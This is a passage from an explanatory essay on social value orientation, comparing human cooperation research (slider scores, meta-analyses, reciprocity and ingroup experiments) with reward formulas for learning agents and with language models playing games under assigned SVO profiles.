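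The models did, however, use the profiles sensibly. In Saponara and colleagues' fitted curves for all eight models combined, the probability of taking at turn 3 of the fair-end game falls from 70 percent for a score of 8° to 35 percent for a score of 37°. Higher scores made taking less likely on every turn except the last turn of the zero-end game, where passing hurts both players. Taking also generally became more likely as the game went on, much as the rising angles in the table would suggest.

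A model can show this pattern without understanding the game well. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the fair-end game, but without a profile it had less than a 23 percent chance of answering all the questions about the rules correctly. The prompt also gives the model a label such as "prosocial", so a model could produce much of the pattern by associating that word with passing.

### The models' own slider answers

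Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the slider without a profile. Scores changed with the presentation even though the allocations stayed the same, which should hardly happen if a model has a stable preference. Scores were higher on average when the prompt asked the model to predict a participant's choice than when it asked for the model's own, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial. Listing the nine options in reverse order lowered scores on average, with clear drops for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano, but GPT-5.4's score rose.

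All the average scores fell between 8° and 37°, the range of the most common human scores. This is weak evidence of a human-like preference, because random answers also average within that range. The models' scores showed no detectable relation to how they played the Centipede Game without a profile. The researchers conclude that a model can be useful for simulating people's preferences without having stable preferences itself.

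### Angles on Mars

Slumbers and colleagues put the angle itself in the prompt. In their version of Port of Mars, a game about a settlement on Mars, five players divide their time between earning points and maintaining shared infrastructure. Some "dirty cards" earn a player points but damage the infrastructure, and if the port collapses, everyone's points drop to zero. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash controlled all five players. Each player was given a description of SVO and an angle of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° or 60°.

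The player at −15° averaged 10 points and spent about 3 blocks of time per round on the port, while the player at 60° averaged 4 points and spent about 7 blocks. The player at −15° took 60 percent of its chances to play a dirty card, compared with 20 percent for the player at 60°, although the decline between these angles was uneven.

The model therefore put the angles in roughly their intended order, but their exact values mean little. The researchers define the angle using the other players' mean reward, then label it with the slider's categories, which class 60° as altruistic. In a group of five, a player at 60° gives each other player's reward only 0.43 times the weight of its own. Nothing in the results suggests that the model calculated this weight rather than responding to the general idea of a more generous player.

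The study has no human players with known SVO scores, so it can't show whether people with these orientations would play this way. The researchers instead compared people from four cultural groups with model players who received descriptions of those groups. The order of the groups for dirty cards was the same among people and model players. The human groups did not differ significantly on maintaining the port, but model players described as community-minded spent at least about twice as much on it as those described as individualists. The descriptions apparently led the model to exaggerate a difference that was hard to find among people.

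## What human cooperation depends on besides the weight on others

A person's SVO only modestly predicts whether they will cooperate in a game. In *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, a meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies, Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009) found an average correlation of 0.30, which corresponds to about 9 percent of the variation in people's choices. The correlation was higher when participants played without pay (0.39) than when they played for money (0.23), and higher in games where people give to a shared pool (0.29) than in games where they take from one (0.22).

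*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies covering 51 personality traits and six kinds of game. Of the 51 traits, SVO best predicted prosocial behavior, with a correlation of 0.26 across 248 samples and 42,779 people. Guilt proneness came next at 0.22. The results for SVO varied so much between studies that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 0.53.

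No trait could predict this behaviour very well, because people behave differently from game to game. Thielmann and colleagues cite research in which the same people's choices in two games correlated at about 0.40. If one shared disposition accounted for that correlation and affected both games equally, even a perfect measure of the disposition would correlate with behaviour in either game at only about 0.63, the square root of 0.40.

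On the other hand, the correlation of 0.26 may overstate how much SVO matters. Thielmann and colleagues warn that the usual SVO tests are game-like choices about dividing money, so part of the correlation probably comes from the similarity of the tasks. The traits they list as altruism and concern for others had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.16.

The correlation also depends on the decision.

| Decision | Samples | Correlation with SVO |
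|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: how much to give | 37 | 0.32 |
| Ultimatum game: how much to offer | 24 | 0.24 |
| Ultimatum game: whether to accept | 25 | −0.03 |
| Trust game: how much to invest | 15 | 0.27 |
| Trust game: how much to return | 6 | 0.40 |
| Social dilemmas: whether or how much to cooperate | 182 | 0.28 |

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The linear formula explains why SVO doesn't predict acceptance. An offer of $2 out of $10 is worth 2 · cos θ + 8 · sin θ to the recipient, which is more than nothing at any angle between −14° and 90°. Selfish, prosocial and altruistic people should therefore all accept. Those who refuse must care about something the angle leaves out, such as equality or how the proposer has treated them.

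For an artificial agent, the angle helps define what the agent maximises. The angle doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since agents at 45° earned almost nothing in Cleanup. But a researcher can train two agents with the same network, game and partners that differ only in their angles. People with different orientations also differ in many other ways, some closely connected with SVO. Agents are therefore better subjects for isolating the effect of a weight, but the weight alone leaves out much of what makes a person cooperative.

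### Expectations

People who care more about others also tend to expect more cooperation from them. In *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018) pooled 33 studies with 4,793 participants and found that prosocial people expected more cooperation than individualists and competitors did, by 0.41 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen prosocial person would expect more cooperation than a randomly chosen individualist or competitor about 61 percent of the time. The difference fell to 0.30 when the researchers adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished.

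Expectations also correlated more strongly with people's own cooperation (0.63) than SVO did (0.32). Pletzer and colleagues estimate that about 38 percent of the link between SVO and cooperation runs through expectations.

This estimate assumes that people form an expectation and then choose. They could instead choose first and then excuse a selfish choice by saying that others would have done the same. Pletzer and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies as evidence against this, because the correlation was the same whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. The evidence only weakens the objection, since people may have already decided when researchers ask about their expectations.

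In the simplest dilemmas, the linear formula leaves no role for expectations. Suppose two people can each pay $1 to give the other $2. Under the formula, each should pay only if their angle is above 26.6°, whatever they expect the other to do. In Madhushani and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, expectations can matter, but where they do, a person following the formula would cooperate with someone they expect to defect and defect against someone they expect to cooperate.

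In ten studies that allowed a comparison, people who expected others to cooperate tended to cooperate themselves. The correlation was 0.68 among prosocial people and 0.58 among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. This counts against the older goal-expectation hypothesis, which holds that people cooperate only if they both want mutual cooperation and expect others to cooperate. If that were right, expectations should matter little to selfish people. A concern for equality could produce the pattern, since it makes matching the other person's choice attractive.

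Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski proposed in 1970 that people expect different things of others because of how others have reacted to them. As Pletzer and colleagues describe this "triangle hypothesis", competitive people provoke competition and come to expect it from everyone. Cooperative people meet both cooperation and competition, so they expect others to vary. A rival explanation is that people of every orientation assume others are like themselves, and a third is that individualists do this most.

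Pletzer and colleagues could not decide between these explanations, which concern beliefs about other people's motives, because the studies asked only how participants expected others to act. Individualists and competitors both tend to defect, so a participant who expected defection could have had either motive in mind.

Evidence on competitors is mixed. Pletzer and colleagues found no difference in expectations between competitors and individualists, but the comparison included only 726 people, few of them competitors, and the result was compatible with a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in either direction. In a much larger sample, Liu and colleagues found that competitors were less trusting than both individualists and prosocial people. This finding concerns trust in people generally rather than expectations about one game, but it suggests that combining the two selfish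 groups hides a real difference.

Neither reward formula has a parameter for expectations. The best defence of this omission is that expectations belong in what an agent learns rather than in its reward. An agent's policy adapts to the partners it trains with, which can have much the same effect as an expectation. In Madhushani and colleagues' Stag Hunt, for example, two equally selfish learners ended up with different policies because they had trained with different partners.

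Training can reproduce the process that Kelley and Stahelski described. When several agents learn together, a selfish agent's behaviour affects what its partners learn, and their behaviour then affects what the selfish agent learns. This is a problem for experiments that train every agent in a group at the same angle. A group at 75° differs from a group at 0° both in its agents' rewards and in the partners they trained with, so a difference in cooperation may come from either. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary an agent's angle and its training partners independently.

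### Reciprocity

People taking an SVO test usually know nothing about the person who will receive the money. Ackermann and colleagues examined what happens when they learn something about that person. In their study, 148 people completed the slider for an unknown person. They then completed it again for each of four real people, after seeing which of four allocations (competitive, individualistic, prosocial or altruistic) that person had chosen in an earlier experiment.

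The design removed most strategic reasons for reciprocating. The four people had not known that anyone would see their choices, so they could not have been generous in order to get something back, and the respondents had no further dealings with them.

| The other person's earlier choice | Average slider score | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 21.1° | | | |
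| Competitive | 12.4° | 59.8% | 16.5% | 23.6% |
| Individualistic | 17.7° | 47.5% | 22.6% | 29.9% |
| Prosocial | 28.7° | 15.3% | 15.3% | 69.4% |
| Altruistic | 28.5° | 15.8% | 18.7% | 65.5% |

Ackermann and colleagues also convert the scores into how much people would give up for the other person to get one more unit. The average was 0.42 for an unknown person, 0.25 for a competitor and 0.58 for a prosocial person. Ann's threshold in the button game was a third, so if we take these averages at face value, a typical participant would press black with a stranger and red with a known competitor.

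A competitor mainly lowered the SVO scores of people who had been generous, and a generous person mainly raised the scores of people who had not been generous. How much a person's score shifted overall was not significantly related to their original score. SVO therefore poorly predicts how strongly someone will react to others, so a model of both would need at least two numbers.

Only about 10 percent of participants never changed their score. Ackermann and colleagues thought that measurement error had inflated the number of changes only slightly, but they relied on the slider's first retest correlation, which was unusually high, so many of the small shifts may be noise. Noise could also explain some of the 23.6 percent who became more generous towards a competitor, but not the average shifts, because random errors would largely cancel out. However, participants had to write down their opinion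 of each person just before dividing the money, which may have encouraged them to react.

A projection-form agent with a fixed angle would complete the slider identically for all four people. It could still learn to reciprocate in a repeated game. Even at 0°, an agent may learn to leave apples for a partner that does the same and to stop when the partner doesn't. But it would reciprocate only to get more reward, and if it understood the situation, it would stop when it had nothing left to gain. Ackermann and colleagues' participants reciprocated even though they had nothing to gain.

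This contrast may be less sharp in practice. An agent trained in long games could keep reciprocating in a final, one-sided choice out of habit, because it never learned to treat that choice differently. Some human reciprocity could arise the same way. The slider experiment can't distinguish such a habit from a real change in how much people care about someone.

A designer could also let the angle respond to the partner:

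θ = θ₀ + k (φ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the agent's usual angle, φ is the angle it attributes to its partner, and k is how far it moves towards φ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). We can test the rule roughly on the slider data, using the average baseline score for θ₀ and the score of a perfectly consistent person of each type for φ. With k = 0.23, the rule predicts an average of 12.5° towards a competitor (observed 12.4°), 18.0° towards an individualist (observed 17.7°) and 30.4° towards an altruist (observed 28.5°). For a prosocial person, the prediction is between 24.8° and 28.4°, depending on how that person answers item 5, and the observed average was 28.7°.

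One extra parameter therefore captures the averages fairly well, but not the differences between individuals. The calculation uses slider scores rather than reward angles, so a designer could not copy the value 0.23 directly.

Designers have usually treated reciprocity and SVO as separate tools. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classes SVO as a "motivational" solution to social dilemmas and reciprocity as a "strategic" one, meaning one that assumes selfish agents. One system it describes divides agents into innovators and imitators and adapts "tit for tat", in which a player repeats its partner's last move. In Ackermann and colleagues' account, by contrast, reciprocity is a change in the person's SVO. Inequality aversion is no substitute for reciprocity, because an inequality-averse agent's reward depends only on how much each agent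 has, so it treats a partner who is ahead by luck the same as one who is ahead through greed.

### Who the other person is

People also treat others differently depending on their relationship with them. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Sawyer, in which people showed very different orientations towards a friend, a stranger and an antagonist. A slider score normally describes only how someone treats a stranger.

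Cooperation also depends on group membership. De Dreu (2010), in *Social value orientation moderates ingroup love but not outgroup hate*, used a game in which people could make sacrifices to help their own group or to harm a rival group. Prosocial people trusted their own group more than selfish people did and sacrificed more for it, but they were no more or less hostile to the rival group.

*Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people could also help everyone. Each participant belonged to one of two groups and decided what to do with units of money. The table shows what each unit paid, in euros.

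| Use of one unit | The participant | Each other member of their group | Each member of the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Give it to their own group, harmless version | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Give it to their own group, harmful version | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Give it to everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In three experiments by Aaldering and colleagues, people preferred giving to their own group over giving to everyone. Prosocial people favoured their own group as long as this did not harm the other one, while individualists favoured their own group either way. The experiments provided no evidence that people wanted to maximise the difference between the groups.

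They also cite a contrary result by Thielmann and Böhm from 2016, in which prosocial people in a competitive setting gave less to their own group than to everyone. The setting therefore seems to affect how much prosocial people favour their own group, but none of these results suggests that they are especially eager to harm outsiders.

The reward formulas average over all the other players, regardless of group. If each group in this game had three members, we calculate that a projection-form agent in the harmless version would keep its money at angles below 68.2°, give to its own group between 68.2° and 78.7°, and give to everyone above that. In the harmful version, it would keep its money below 71.6° and give to everyone above that. It would never give only to its own group, because the losses to outsiders would cancel most of the gains to its fellow members.

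An agent at 75° therefore favours its own group only when this harms nobody, as the prosocial participants did. But it does so because a gift to its own group returns 50 cents to the agent, while a gift to everyone returns 25 cents. It would be indifferent between giving to two members of its own group and giving the same amount to two members of the other group, if the cost to itself were the same. The formula also fails to describe the individualists, since an agent at 0° never gives.

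The formula's defenders could reply that group membership changes what people expect of others, not how much they care about them. Aaldering and colleagues discuss one theory that people help their own group because they expect its members to help in return. De Dreu's results partly support this, because trust in the group statistically accounted for prosocial people's greater sacrifices, while concern for fairness did not. Expectations do not as easily explain why people split money differently with friends than with antagonists.

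A designer can also give each co-player a separate weight. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent maximises 0.6 · r₁ + 0.2 · r₂ + 0.2 · r₃, where r₁ is its own reward and r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of two co-players. Its weight on each co-player is a third of its weight on itself, which corresponds to an angle of 18.4° towards each. The two co-players' weights could be unequal, for example to favour a teammate. With separate weights, one angle no longer describes the agent, and five agents would need 20 angles, one for each agent's attitude to each of the others.

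### Where an orientation comes from

Nobody chooses a person's SVO in advance. Paul Van Lange and colleagues introduced the triple-dominance measure in a 1997 paper that was mainly about how orientations develop, and they called their evidence preliminary. Slider scores are highly stable over five months, but they could still change over a lifetime. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues left it to future research whether events such as a new job, a change in income or voluntary work affect SVO.

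Designers originally fixed the weights, but a survey by Li and colleagues describes a gradual move away from this. One researcher drew the weights at random to see whether cooperation would emerge, but used only positive weights and so excluded competitors. Others adjusted the weights during training. For example, Gemp and colleagues use the "price of anarchy", which compares a game's worst stable outcome with its best possible one, and look for weights that bring the two closer together.

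Li and colleagues' own method, RESVO, lets orientations emerge from sharing:

1. Each agent learns what share of its reward to give to each of the others.
2. The shares that an agent receives determine how much it gains when each of the others does well. The researchers treat these shares as the agent's SVO.
3. A mathematical constraint keeps the agents' sets of weights from all being unrelated, so that the weights can represent a limited number of roles.
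4. Each agent's policy receives a description of its role as an input, unlike the actor in McKee, Bai and Fiske's design.
5. Training also rewards a close link between roles and long-term behaviour, so that an observer could tell an agent's role from what it does.

The aim is for agents to divide labour. In Cleanup, for example, one agent can clean the river while another picks apples and shares the reward. Li and colleagues report that their agents cooperated and divided labour stably in dilemmas of varying complexity.

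The result may not be an orientation in the psychologists' sense. If Ben gives Ann a fifth of everything he earns, she has a reason to help him earn more even if she doesn't care about him. In interdependence theory, Ben's gift would change Ann's given matrix, whereas SVO is supposed to explain how she transforms that matrix. Both can lead to the same formula for an agent's reward, but if Ben stopped sharing his earnings, a prosocial Ann would keep helping him and a selfish Ann would not.

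Training methods keep the weights on others' rewards that help agents reach a goal the designer has chosen, such as a high total reward. No designer shapes people's orientations toward a goal, and many people remain individualists even though their groups would do better if they were not.

A defender of the formulas can argue that an angle only needs to describe what someone wants, not how they came to want it. This is fair if researchers only want to predict behaviour at a given moment. The defence is weaker if they want to know how an agent will respond to new experience, because an angle fixed by the designer can't change with experience the way a person's orientation may.

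### Access to others' rewards

An agent can give weight to others' rewards only if it has access to them. Both reward formulas use every player's exact reward at every step. Li and colleagues consider this undesirable because designers may want to keep their agents' reward functions private or change them without telling anyone. RESVO avoids this problem by having agents share part of their rewards without revealing the proportion, so the recipient can't work out the whole amount.

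People rarely have such information either. They have to infer how others are doing from what others say and do, and they may be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' task with the caps and pens, participants saw no payoff for the next person and had to notice that taking the only item of its kind would leave that person without a choice.

Two facts narrow this gap. Psychologists' tests of SVO already make the same unrealistic assumption, since the slider shows people the exact payoffs to both parties for every option. And McKee, Bai and Fiske's agents need others' rewards only during training, so they can later treat a person considerately without access to that person's score.

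The agent has learned to protect only the other player's score. In the game Coins, it learns to avoid making that player lose two points, whether the player is a copy of itself or a person who finds the loss upsetting, amusing or irrelevant. People can ask what a loss means to someone, and they may weigh the same two points differently depending on the answer.

The formulas can also be used with imperfect information, but errors affect them differently. Suppose an agent has to estimate the others' rewards, and its errors cancel out on average whatever it does. In the projection form, the errors also cancel out in the agent's total reward, so the best policy stays the same, though the agent may take longer to learn it. In the penalty form, they don't cancel out. If the true outcome is exactly on target, an error in either direction makes it look off target, and the agent is penalized.

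Consistently underestimating what others gain or lose has the same effect as a smaller angle. If an agent notices only half of these gains and losses, it acts as if its weight on others were half as large, so an agent at 45° behaves like one at 26.6°. The same would apply to people who follow the linear formula. If Ann's angle is 30°, she should press black in the button game. But if she notices only half of what Ben gains from it, she will act like someone at 16.1° and press red. A researcher couldn't tell from her choice alone whether she cared too little about Ben or underestimated his gain.
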